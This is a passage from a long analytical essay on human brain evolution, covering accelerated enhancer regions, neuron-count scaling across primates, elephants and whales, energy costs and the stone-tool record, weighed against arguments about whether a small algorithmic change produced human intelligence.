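HARE5 is the accelerated region with the best evidence for an effect on brain size. It is an enhancer of FZD8, a gene for a receptor in the WNT signalling system, which helps control how progenitors divide. In 2015, Debra Silver's team at Duke University put the human version of HARE5 into some mice and the chimpanzee version into others. Yong (2015), in *Fast-Evolving Human DNA Leads to Bigger-Brained Mice*, reports that the human version became active slightly earlier and across more of the fetal brain. Progenitors divided every 9 hours instead of every 12, and the brains grew 12 per cent bigger.

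The geneticist Eddy Rubin told Yong that the result needed "a grain of salt", because the mice might have had several copies of the enhancer in different parts of the genome. The number and position of those copies could have caused the difference. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, the mice also had an added copy of the mouse *Fzd8* gene, which the enhancers controlled.

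Silver's laboratory answered much of this criticism ten years later. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) used genome editing to give mice the human enhancer. The mice still developed a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons, and the activity of different parts of the cortex became more independent. Early in development, progenitors produced more progenitors like themselves, which could later produce more neurons.

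The team also swapped the enhancer between human and chimpanzee stem cells. Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* reports that human cells with the chimpanzee version produced fewer neural progenitors, and chimpanzee cells with the human version produced more. If other differences between the two species' cells were responsible, changing the enhancer should have had little effect. Yong had counted 16 DNA letters that differ between the two versions, but Liu and colleagues traced the human version's stronger activity to four changes in the human line.

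Four letters hold at most 8 bits, so even a strict limit on the speed of selection leaves plenty of time for such a change. ARHGAP11B, the duplicated gene that enlarges the marmoset cortex, may have a more dramatic effect. But HARE5 supports the small-change argument better in one way, because the cortex grew after a few letters changed in a switch that apes already had, without any new gene or protein.

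But the growth was modest. Duke University describes the cortex of the 2025 mice as "slightly larger", and Silver calls the changes subtle. Even at the 12 per cent reported in 2015, it would take about ten successive increases to triple a brain's size. Whole brains were measured in mice, while the evidence for the four letters comes from cells and organoids, so it is unclear how much those letters alone would enlarge an ape's brain.

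### Accelerated regions in neurons

Accelerated regions may also affect neurons after they form. Yin Shen's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, grew neurons from human and chimpanzee stem cells and studied 20 accelerated regions in both. The researchers silenced the regions with CRISPR interference, in which a short guide molecule brings a blocking protein to a chosen piece of DNA. According to Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, HAR202 reduces the activity of a brain gene called NPAS3, while another region increases the activity of PUM2, which helps stem cells keep their ability to become neurons.

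Shen's team then edited individual DNA letters in a region called HAR26. One human variant made the gene SOCS2 more active and caused neurons to grow more neurites, the thin projections that send and receive signals. Gadye reports that human neurons in the study grew several neurites, while chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two until the researchers gave the chimpanzee cells human accelerated regions.

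The number of neurites on a young neuron in a dish is a poor guide to the wiring of an adult brain, so this result does not show that these regions make human neurons better connected. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans* (Schörnig, Ju and colleagues, 2021) found that chimpanzee and bonobo neurons had a greater total length of neurites than human neurons during their first two weeks. The two results could both be right, because a cell can have a few long projections or many short ones.

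### Deleted switches and tests of thousands of variants

The human lineage also lost some switches completely. Song and colleagues report that recent searches of conserved DNA found 10,032 human-specific deletions of up to 30 letters and 930 deletions of more than 50 letters.

In *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions*, Fair, Pavlovic and colleagues (2025) tested 6,358 deletions of at least 50 DNA letters, whether or not the missing DNA was conserved. Since humans no longer have these sequences, the researchers used 170,904 guide molecules to silence them in chimpanzee stem cells, then checked whether the cells multiplied faster or slower. They examined 558 of the deletions more closely and found 38 that affected growth. They concluded that such deletions are "largely dispensable" for stem cell growth.

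They also measured gene activity for about 180 of the 6,358 deletions, chosen because they affected growth or had chemical signs of being switches. Of these, 20, or about 11 per cent, control the activity of a gene. That is 0.3 per cent of all 6,358, but the unmeasured deletions may include more, and stem cells would not reveal most switches that work only in the brain.

One of the 20 removed a switch for MBD3, a gene that helps stem cells stop multiplying and start specialising. Silencing that switch in chimpanzee cells cut the gene's activity by nearly half, and the cells multiplied faster. MBD3 is also about a third less active in human stem cells than in chimpanzee ones. Fair and colleagues suggest losing the switch may have helped human neural progenitors multiply for longer, though they did not test this in a growing brain.

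Tests of single-letter changes give similarly low rates. Song and colleagues put the share of variants that alter an enhancer's activity at between 3 and 30 per cent, depending on the study. One study in Whalen and Pollard's comparison tested 14,042 variants that distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals and other archaic humans, and about 3 per cent of them, still more than 400, made a difference. Song and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers disrupted 409 accelerated regions in neural stem cells. Disrupting 15 of these regions changed how fast the cells multiplied.

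These rates are probably too low, because each experiment covers only a few cell types and looks for one kind of effect. Many genes also have several enhancers that do the same job, so silencing one may change nothing. But a reporter assay can also detect an effect on a test gene that would make no difference to an animal.

### How timing magnifies a small edit

A slight change to a switch can have a large effect if it acts early, while cells are still multiplying. One extra round of doubling among progenitors could give a brain twice as many neurons. If progenitors normally double 20 times, an altered enhancer can add that round by making this phase only 5 per cent longer. The cells already have the machinery to divide, move into place and form connections, so the enhancer needs no instructions for building the extra neurons. The change only keeps part of that machinery running for longer.

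Real brains are less sensitive to the speed of cell division than simple doubling would suggest. At the rates measured in the 2015 mice, progenitors with the human version of HARE5 could divide four times in 36 hours and the others only three times, which would produce twice as many cells as the others. Yet the brains were only 12 per cent larger, because many progenitors stop doubling early and start producing neurons.

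Timing can also change the proportions of the cortex. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that the cortex produces deep-layer neurons first and upper-layer neurons later. Extra basal progenitors therefore add mostly upper-layer neurons. A single change in how long these progenitors multiply can both enlarge the brain and alter its structure.

Changes in gene activity can also slow cell division. The Allen Institute describes a gene, PPP1R17, that lies next to two accelerated regions and is active in the developing cortex of humans but not of mice or ferrets. When researchers added extra PPP1R17 protein to mouse brain cells, the cells divided more slowly. Slower cells can still produce more neurons if they keep dividing for much longer. Christopher Walsh, who led the research, suggests that slow division may also help cells copy their DNA accurately. Human neurons also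 mature more slowly than those of other apes, and duplicated genes such as SRGAP2C contribute to the delay.

Most of what these switches control is old. Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, identified 2,963 genes that accelerated regions target in both human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. Song and colleagues report that humans and mice share most types of brain cell, in broadly similar proportions. So the human brain could have changed a great deal without much new design, as the small-change argument requires. But such changes have large effects only because they act on a cortex that had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

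### Thousands of regions and few known effects

The small-change argument would be much stronger if one or two switches accounted for most of the difference between human and ape brains. Song and colleagues say nobody knows whether human traits came from a few large changes or many small ones, but they expect many of the useful changes to have small effects. If so, the brain is like other polygenic traits, and selection could have improved it gradually. HARE5 is also unlikely to be typical. Silver's team chose it from a list of thousands because it showed signs of being an enhancer in the developing brain. HARE5 is one of only a handful of human-specific changes outside protein-coding DNA that researchers have firmly linked to any trait, more than 20 years after the first human genome was sequenced.

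Whalen and Pollard point out that chimpanzees have their own accelerated regions, in roughly similar numbers. These also cluster near genes for brain development. Having thousands of rapidly changed switches therefore can't explain why humans are unusual, though a few particular switches may.

A region with many changes may still work much as it did before. *Machine learning dissection of human accelerated regions in primate neurodevelopment* (Whalen, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) used a computer model to predict the effect of each human-chimpanzee difference in 2,645 accelerated regions. In 43 per cent of the regions, some variants had large predicted effects in opposite directions. One mutation may have weakened an enhancer and a later one restored it, so that together they had little effect on the brain.

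Mutations can also offset one another across a larger stretch of DNA. Fair and colleagues found a deletion that should have made the gene RPL26 less active in humans, since silencing the same sequence in chimpanzee cells reduced the gene's activity by about 40 per cent. But in cells that contain both genomes, the human copy of the gene was more active than the chimpanzee copy. Both copies encounter the same proteins in these cells, so the difference must come from the DNA near each copy. Other mutations there must therefore have more than made up for the deletion.

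Some regions may have changed quickly for reasons other than natural selection. During recombination, a strand of DNA from one parent can pair with a strand from the other, leaving a mismatch where their letters differ. When cells repair the mismatch, they tend to keep a G or C over an A or T. This bias can spread a variant through a population even if the variant has no effect on its carriers or slightly harms them. All 18 changes in HAR1, the most famous accelerated region, replaced an A or T with a G or C. If changes in both directions were equally likely, that would happen about once in 262,000 tries, so biased repair is a serious alternative to selection as an explanation for HAR1.

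Whalen and Pollard report that selection explains most accelerated regions better than biased repair or a loss of function does. A region that had lost its function would gain changes at the ordinary rate, about 0.6 per 100 letters in the human line. Accelerated regions average nearly three times that rate. Some of the excess is luck, because geneticists chose these regions for having many changes.

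The link between accelerated regions and thinking is still indirect. Rare mutations in these regions are associated with autism, and Whalen and Pollard cite an estimate that such mutations may account for 5 per cent of cases among children whose parents are related. This suggests the regions matter for normal brain development. But as with FOXP2, damage to DNA can disrupt an ability even if changes to that DNA did not create it.

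The study that comes closest to testing cognition is Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025), *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. It examined HAR123, an enhancer 442 letters long that humans share with nearly all other mammals, and found nine differences between the human and chimpanzee versions. Both versions were equally strong in human stem cells, but the human one was slightly better at turning those cells into neural progenitors. The researchers also deleted the enhancer from mice and compared 16 of them with 16 ordinary mice. The altered mice learned and remembered a target's location normally but struggled to learn its new position after the researchers moved it, which suggests that mice need the enhancer to adapt to changed information. The experiment cannot show whether the nine differences made humans more flexible, because the altered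 mice had neither version.

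## Brain size, neuron numbers and cortical structure

Most of the genetic changes with a known effect on the human cortex make old processes run longer. Such changes should produce an enlarged ape brain, not a new kind of brain. Anatomists can test this by checking whether the human brain has the cells and proportions expected of a primate brain its size.

### Counting the cells

Until 2009, the accepted figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons, which nobody could trace to a measurement. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues replaced it using a method called the isotropic fractionator. They cut a brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They then shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, dye the DNA and count the nuclei in a tiny sample. If 100 nanolitres contain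 100 nuclei and the total volume is 50 millilitres, the block had 50 million cells. To find how many were neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons.

In stereology, the main alternative, researchers count cells inside small frames placed at random on thin slices of intact tissue, calculate the density, and multiply it by the volume of the region. The two methods usually give similar results when researchers apply both carefully to the same tissue.

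The new method gave an average of 86 billion neurons, but from only four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with such a small sample the true average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he could find used the same method on five elderly women. Its average was 67 billion, with the true average likely between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained why it is lower.

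### The primate scaling rule

Two brains of the same weight can have different numbers of neurons, because brain mass and neuron number are related differently in different groups of mammals. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that rodent brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.5, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Larger rodent brains also have larger neurons. In primates the power is close to 1, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy.

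Primates can therefore pack many more neurons into a large brain. A giraffe's brain is about 50% heavier than a chimpanzee's but has only a quarter as many neurons in the cortex. Under the rodent scaling rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have about 12 billion neurons, and a brain with 86 billion would weigh around 30 kilograms.

The human brain fits the primate rule well. It is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons, if the chimpanzee figure of 28 billion is right. That figure, like the gorilla's 33 billion, is a prediction from the rule. The human cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, has about four neurons for each one in the cortex, which is the usual ratio for mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the brainstem and other deep structures is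 also normal for a primate, though not the highest. The human cortex makes up about 80 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, a typical share for a mammal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, interviewed Herculano-Houzel about these findings in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014). The introduction describes the human brain as ordinary for a primate in its cellular composition but remarkable for its number of neurons.

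The fit is approximate, however, and the human average is uncertain by tens of billions of neurons, so a moderate departure from the rule could easily go undetected. One version of the rule, which predicts cortical neurons from the weight of the whole brain, gives 24.5 billion for humans, against a count of about 16 billion. It also overestimates the chimpanzee's number, though by less. So there is no sign that humans have more cortical neurons than expected for a primate brain of this size, and they may have fewer.

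### Elephants and dolphins

Herculano-Houzel suggested in her chapter that human abilities might come simply from the total number of neurons in the brain, and predicted that humans would have more than any other animal. That prediction failed when Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

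Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. This is reasonable, because the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may do a specialised job. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that they help control the trunk, which has about 90,000 separate muscle bundles. But the researchers narrowed their claim after seeing the elephant's neuron count, so the elephant is weak evidence for the narrower claim.

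In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology to study ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the layered part that makes up most of the cortex. That is far more than humans have, and they argued that it contradicts the supposed link between cortical neurons and intelligence.

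*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) used the isotropic fractionator and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a species for which stereology had given 12.8 billion. The lower number matches what the scaling rule for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives, predicts for a cortex of that size. The same rule predicts about 3.5 billion for brains as heavy as those of the ten pilot whales, less than a tenth of the stereological estimate.

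| Species | Brain mass (kg) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 | 28 (predicted) | 6–7 |
| Gorilla | 0.57 | 33 (predicted) | 8–9 (estimated) |
| African elephant | 4.6 | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 | 57 | 3.2 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 | no count | 37.2 (stereology) or 3.5 (predicted) |
| Killer whale, the largest dolphin | 6.1 | no count | 4.7 (predicted) |

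Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high estimates on undersampling. The earlier minke whale study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames so small that the average frame probably contained less than one neuron. Undersampling would explain scattered results better than consistently high ones. A random sample of 200 cells should be wrong by about 7 per cent in either direction, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. If the estimates were four or ten times too high, the frames must have fallen disproportionately on dense patches of cortex, or something else must have gone wrong.

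The new count also has weaknesses, because it comes from one whale and depends on the antibody labelling every neuron. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion cortical neurons, the researchers would have recorded them as other cells, raising that total of 133 billion by only 7 per cent, too little for anyone to notice. However, the antibody did label 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum. The low count is more likely to be right because it agrees with data from the whales' relatives, but an isotropic fractionator count of a dolphin would be much better evidence than a prediction.

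If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain intelligence. If it has 3 or 4 billion, ranking species by this number gives a plausible order, with humans first, then great apes, then elephants, and whales in the same range as monkeys. But comparing these counts assumes that a neuron contributes equally to intelligence in every species. Minke whale neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than giraffe neurons, and may spend much of their energy producing heat. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the evidence linking neuron numbers to cognitive performance is ambiguous even among primates, the most studied group.

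### Is the human brain out of proportion?

The human brain is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of human weight, and three times as heavy as expected for a primate. People have long used this ratio to explain human intelligence, but it is a poor guide to the intelligence of other species. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

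Herculano-Houzel proposes that the great apes are the outliers, because their bodies grew large while their brains did not. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, found this explanation incomplete. Using living and fossil species, they identified a shift in the relation between brain and body size when hominins, the human line, separated from other primates, and another when humans and Neanderthals separated from other hominins. Brain growth within the human line also sped up.

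Both findings can be true, because a brain can have the normal number of neurons for a primate brain of its size and still be far larger than expected for its body size. Miller and colleagues show that brain growth in the human line was exceptional, but it could still have followed the usual primate rule for adding neurons.

Anatomists disagree more sharply about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, important for planning and self-control. *The prefrontal cortex* cites Brodmann's old measurements, in which it covers 29 per cent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus monkeys. In *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, Passingham argues that a monkey's brain enlarged to human size would still differ from a human one. He notes that our neocortex is 35 per cent larger than the trend in other primates predicts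 for a brain of this size, and that area 10, at the very front, takes up twice as much of the brain in humans as in chimpanzees.

The prefrontal cortex can take up a larger share of a bigger brain without any special change, because some parts of the brain always grow faster than others. Suppose its size scales as the size of the rest of the cortex to the power of 1.2, and it starts at 17 per cent of the total. If the rest triples, the prefrontal cortex grows 3.7-fold and its share rises to 20 per cent. Only a share above that would need another explanation. Brodmann's 29 per cent is well above it, but the power of 1.2 is only an example, and whether the human share exceeds the trend depends on which species researchers use to fit it.

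The definition of "prefrontal" also matters. Passingham counts only the frontal cortex with a distinct layer of small, grain-like cells. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* counts everything in the frontal lobe except the strip that controls movement. It also found the region enlarged in humans compared with chimpanzees, particularly the frontal pole and areas linked to toolmaking and speech.

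Neuron numbers follow a different pattern. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. That share amounts to 1.3 billion neurons in humans and about half a billion in chimpanzees, so humans have roughly 2.5 times as many prefrontal neurons.

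If the prefrontal cortex gained volume faster than it gained neurons, the extra space must hold other things, such as dendrites and the fibres that connect distant areas. *A Brain for Speech* concludes that the prefrontal cortex grew along with other regions that combine information, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less. This looks like a change in the proportions of an existing brain rather than the addition of a new part, though it could still matter a great deal.

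### Unusual neurons

Human neurons differ from those of laboratory animals in ways that might affect how they process information. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in one part of the human cortex and 137,600 in the same part of the mouse cortex. Human neurons there have many more dendritic branches than mouse neurons. Interneurons, which mostly quieten nearby neurons, make up 30 per cent of the neurons in this part of the human cortex and 12 per cent in the mouse.

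Comparing humans with mice cannot show which changes came after the human line split from chimpanzees, because the lines leading to mice and humans separated many tens of millions of years earlier. The differences between humans and chimpanzees are smaller. *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution* reports that neurons in the human prefrontal cortex have longer dendrites with more branches than those of chimpanzees. But *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* found that chimpanzees' prefrontal neurons are more elaborate than those in their sensory and motor areas, as in humans and macaques. Humans seem to have extended a pattern that their ancestors already had.

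Newer studies sort thousands of individual cells by the genes active in them. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) compared the striatum, a deep structure that helps control movement and habits, across species. Neurons made up 26 per cent of the human cells, a proportion similar to that in chimpanzees and lower than in macaques, marmosets and mice. Across the whole brain, humans and mice share most cell types. These surveys don't rule out a new algorithm, because one could run on old cell types if their connections changed. But they do remove the easiest way of finding one, which would have been a type of neuron that only humans have.

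### Energy and the returns to a bigger brain

Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of the brain that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, since otherwise selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy. Whether this follows depends on how the benefit of a brain rises with its size. Suppose a brain with N neurons and algorithms of quality A increases fitness by √(AN), and the energy each neuron uses reduces fitness by c. Selection then favours N = A/(4c²), where the benefit of one more neuron equals c. Doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles this optimal size, even though returns to size diminish, with four times as many neurons bringing only twice the benefit. If the benefit is instead ln(AN), the optimal size is 1/c regardless of algorithm quality. If the benefit has a ceiling, as with 1 − e^(−AN), then once the algorithms are good enough, further improvements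 reduce the optimal size.

Brain growth is therefore evidence against a low ceiling on useful thinking, provided that the biological burden of extra neurons stayed the same. It is not evidence that each extra neuron added more than the one before, because a brain can still grow when each neuron adds less than the last.

The burden of supporting each neuron probably changed. In the first formula, the best brain size triples if that burden falls by 42 per cent, with no change in algorithms. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain needs about 516 and a chimpanzee's about 168. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, a gorilla takes at least eight hours a day to find food and eat, and would need another hour and a half to feed a human-sized brain. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking removed this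 limit by providing more energy from the same food in less time. Meat and tools for pounding or cutting food could also have helped.

The estimate of 6 kilocalories assumes that neurons of every size use the same energy, but Herculano-Houzel's group has since found that larger neurons receive more. This matters little when comparing humans and chimpanzees if their neurons are similar in size. The general point holds either way, because an ape that suddenly has enough energy for more neurons may grow them even if its algorithms stay the same.

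This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that evolution would have enlarged the brains of early hominins much sooner if size were enough. He is right that brain size can change quickly. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) studied guppies bred for large or small brains. The two groups differed by more than 15 per cent in relative brain mass, with a matching difference in neuron numbers. But breeders feed their fish, while a wild ape with a larger brain has to find the extra food every day and could starve in a bad season, however useful the brain might be at other times.

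A large head makes birth more dangerous, so brains must have become valuable enough to outweigh that danger as well as the energy they use. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, but less than it first appears to, because human babies do much of their brain growth after birth, when the width of the mother's pelvis no longer matters. Like cooking, a change in the timing of growth could have made a large adult brain easier to evolve without improving any algorithm.

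Social competition could instead have raised the benefit of a larger brain. If a hominin gained mates or allies by outwitting others, it had to be cleverer than its neighbours. Once everyone's brain had grown, a still larger brain would bring the same advantage again. Miller and colleagues say the acceleration they found fits a self-reinforcing process, and an arms race of this kind is one candidate. In such a race, each increase in brain size could still substantially raise the number of offspring, even if it improved problem-solving less than the last.

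Neanderthals are another reason to be careful. From skull volumes, Herculano-Houzel and a colleague estimated that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern human range. The estimate assumes the primate rule, so it can't be used to test that rule. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* says that Neanderthals and modern humans reached their high ratios of brain to body by different evolutionary paths. If two lines evolved very large brains separately, a shared condition such as better food or intense competition is at least as good an explanation as a new algorithm in one of them. Alternatively, both lines might have inherited a better algorithm from a common ancestor, in which case it existed for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans achieved anything spectacular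 with it.

### Brain size and test scores

AI Impacts describes a related argument, which it finds weak, based on differences among living people. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and small differences in intelligence seem to matter a lot for some skills, such as inventing theories in physics. The argument is that if a slightly larger brain helps that much, the much larger increases possible with computers might help enormously.

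Brain-scan studies usually find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and test scores. At a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 10 per cent) larger than average would score on average 3.6 IQ points above the mean, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. Brain volume would account statistically for about 6 per cent of the variance in scores.

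Extending that relation to apes gives an implausible result. Tripling a brain takes 11 or 12 successive increases of 10 per cent, which would put humans about 41 IQ points ahead of chimpanzees. IQ scores rank people against other people, and there is no reason to think they measure the difference between a person and an ape. The calculation also assumes that the same percentage increase has the same effect at every brain size.

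The correlation between brain size and test scores also does not establish that larger brains cause higher scores. Good nutrition and health in childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, yet men and women have about the same average scores.

A larger brain may not have more neurons than a smaller one from the same species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* compared 19 mice and found that those with more brain cells tended to have smaller cells, so brain size was a poor guide to the number of cells. Among the five women whose brain counts Goriely examined, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a trend, but they illustrate why a rule that works across primates can fail within one species. Humans have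 two or three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, while two people with different brain sizes may have nearly the same number.

### A larger brain without a new algorithm

The evidence mostly supports describing the human brain as an enlarged primate brain with somewhat altered proportions and more elaborate neurons. Such a change is simple to specify, since fewer than two extra rounds of cell division would supply the additional neurons. The more distinctive step came long before the human line existed, when primates became able to add neurons without making each one larger.

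This evidence weakens the version of the small-change argument in which humans gained a new algorithm. If human and chimpanzee brains work in much the same way, comparing them provides no example of a new algorithm transforming an otherwise ordinary brain. The evidence better supports the version based on size, since an ape brain became a human one mostly by growing.

But comparing monkeys with chimpanzees reveals a problem with the size version of the argument. A human has about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee has nearly four times as many as a rhesus monkey, which has 1.7 billion. If ability simply rose with the number of neurons, the step from monkey to chimpanzee should have been the larger one. Chimpanzees are cleverer than monkeys, but by less than humans are cleverer than chimpanzees. Either the human increase crossed a threshold that the earlier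 one did not reach, or much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees did not come from individual brains.

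## How quickly human abilities rose, by fossils, tools and ancient DNA

If the human brain crossed a threshold, abilities should have risen sharply soon afterwards. Whether they did depends on what we measure. Brains grew slowly over more than two million years, stone tools became complicated mainly in the past 600,000 years, and the human population has grown more than a thousandfold in the past 10,000 years.

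### The sequence in years and generations

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the first Oldowan tools, sharp flakes knocked off a hand-held stone, to about 2.9 million years ago. Most of the other Stone Age dates below come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025). It lists 103 skills and customs and dates each from when it appears consistently, ignoring earlier examples that archaeologists dispute. The table uses 6 million years ago for the split and 25 years per generation.

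| Event | Years ago | Generations ago | Share of time since the split already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 6 million | 240,000 | 0% |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | 132,000 | 45% |
| Marked brain growth in *Homo* | 2 million | 80,000 | 67% |
| Handaxes | 1.7 million | 68,000 | 72% |
| Regular fire-making | 400,000 | 16,000 | 93% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 | 95% |
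| Ornaments | 140,000 | 5,600 | 97.7% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 400 | 99.8% |
| Industry | 250 | 10 | 99.996% |

### Whether brains grew in steps

Australopithecus had a brain of about 450 millilitres, and modern humans and Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Over 3 million years, the increase averaged less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation.

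An average can hide jumps, though. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that hominin species hardly changed while they existed. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes their view that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better than others.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 skulls. For each skull, they used the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. If Gould and Eldredge were right, later species should have larger brains for their body size, but later members of the same species should not. Instead, they found that brains grew over time within species, and that a species' date made no significant difference once they allowed for body mass. The number of times a lineage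 had split into new species made no difference either. Because the dates, body weights and family tree are all uncertain, they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

Brain size also increased faster within later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. This fits Yudkowsky's description of brain size rising at a steady or increasing rate. But it doesn't show that improvements stayed equally easy to find, because stronger selection would also have sped up the increase.

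*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disagrees, pointing to long periods in which brains did not grow, sometimes across the whole Old World. Both readings have defenders because there are so few fossils. Püschel and colleagues have the better case because they measured the two kinds of change separately and got similar results when they sorted the fossils into species differently. Even if some growth came in steps, a step that looks instantaneous in the fossil record could have taken thousands of years.

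The brain's organisation and size changed at different times. Skulls preserve only faint marks of the brain's surface, but in 2021 Marcia Ponce de León, Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues used these marks to argue that the earliest *Homo* still had ape-like frontal lobes. A more human arrangement appeared between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains 300,000 years ago, but that the rounder modern shape developed gradually and was complete only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether or how the change in shape affected thinking.

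Two small-brained species also complicate the link between brain size and ability. *Homo floresiensis* lived on Flores, Indonesia, until about 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated stone tools with a brain of around 430 millilitres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. It may have had larger-brained ancestors and kept some of their brain organisation as it shrank. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Since 2023, Lee Berger and his team have argued that *naledi* buried its dead deep in a cave and engraved the walls. Critics reply that the bodies could have got there in other ways and that nobody has dated the engravings. The Flores tools are firmer evidence, and they suggest that competent toolmaking did not require a brain three times the size of an ape's.

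### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Tools give a more direct record of what hominins could do. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture, in which people pass on and improve knowledge until no individual could have invented it alone. They counted the distinct steps in making each type of tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, also by Paige and Perreault, lists 33 possible techniques and covers 100 archaeological sites.

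To learn how complicated a tool could get without cumulative culture, researchers counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no experience of working stone, and by striking stones at random. These took 1 to 6 steps. According to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, tools from before 1.8 million years ago took 2 to 4 steps, well within that range. Tools from the next 1.2 million years took 4 to 7, barely above it. Tools made after about 600,000 years ago took 5 to 18, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

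The longest recipe therefore gained about three steps in 1.2 million years and then 11 in 600,000. At the earlier rate, those 11 steps would have taken more than 4 million years. The later rise is well above the past trend, but it is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because it was spread over 24,000 generations and no single advance produced it.

The speedup in stone tool complexity may also have been less abrupt than it looks. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the analysis, included only 12 sites older than 770,000 years and 44 younger ones. The more sites archaeologists sample from a period, the more likely they are to find an unusually complicated tool. Before correcting for this, Paige estimated that progress sped up between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he used only about three of the younger sites at a time,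 the range widened to cover nearly the whole 3.3-million-year record, although the past million years remained the most likely period.

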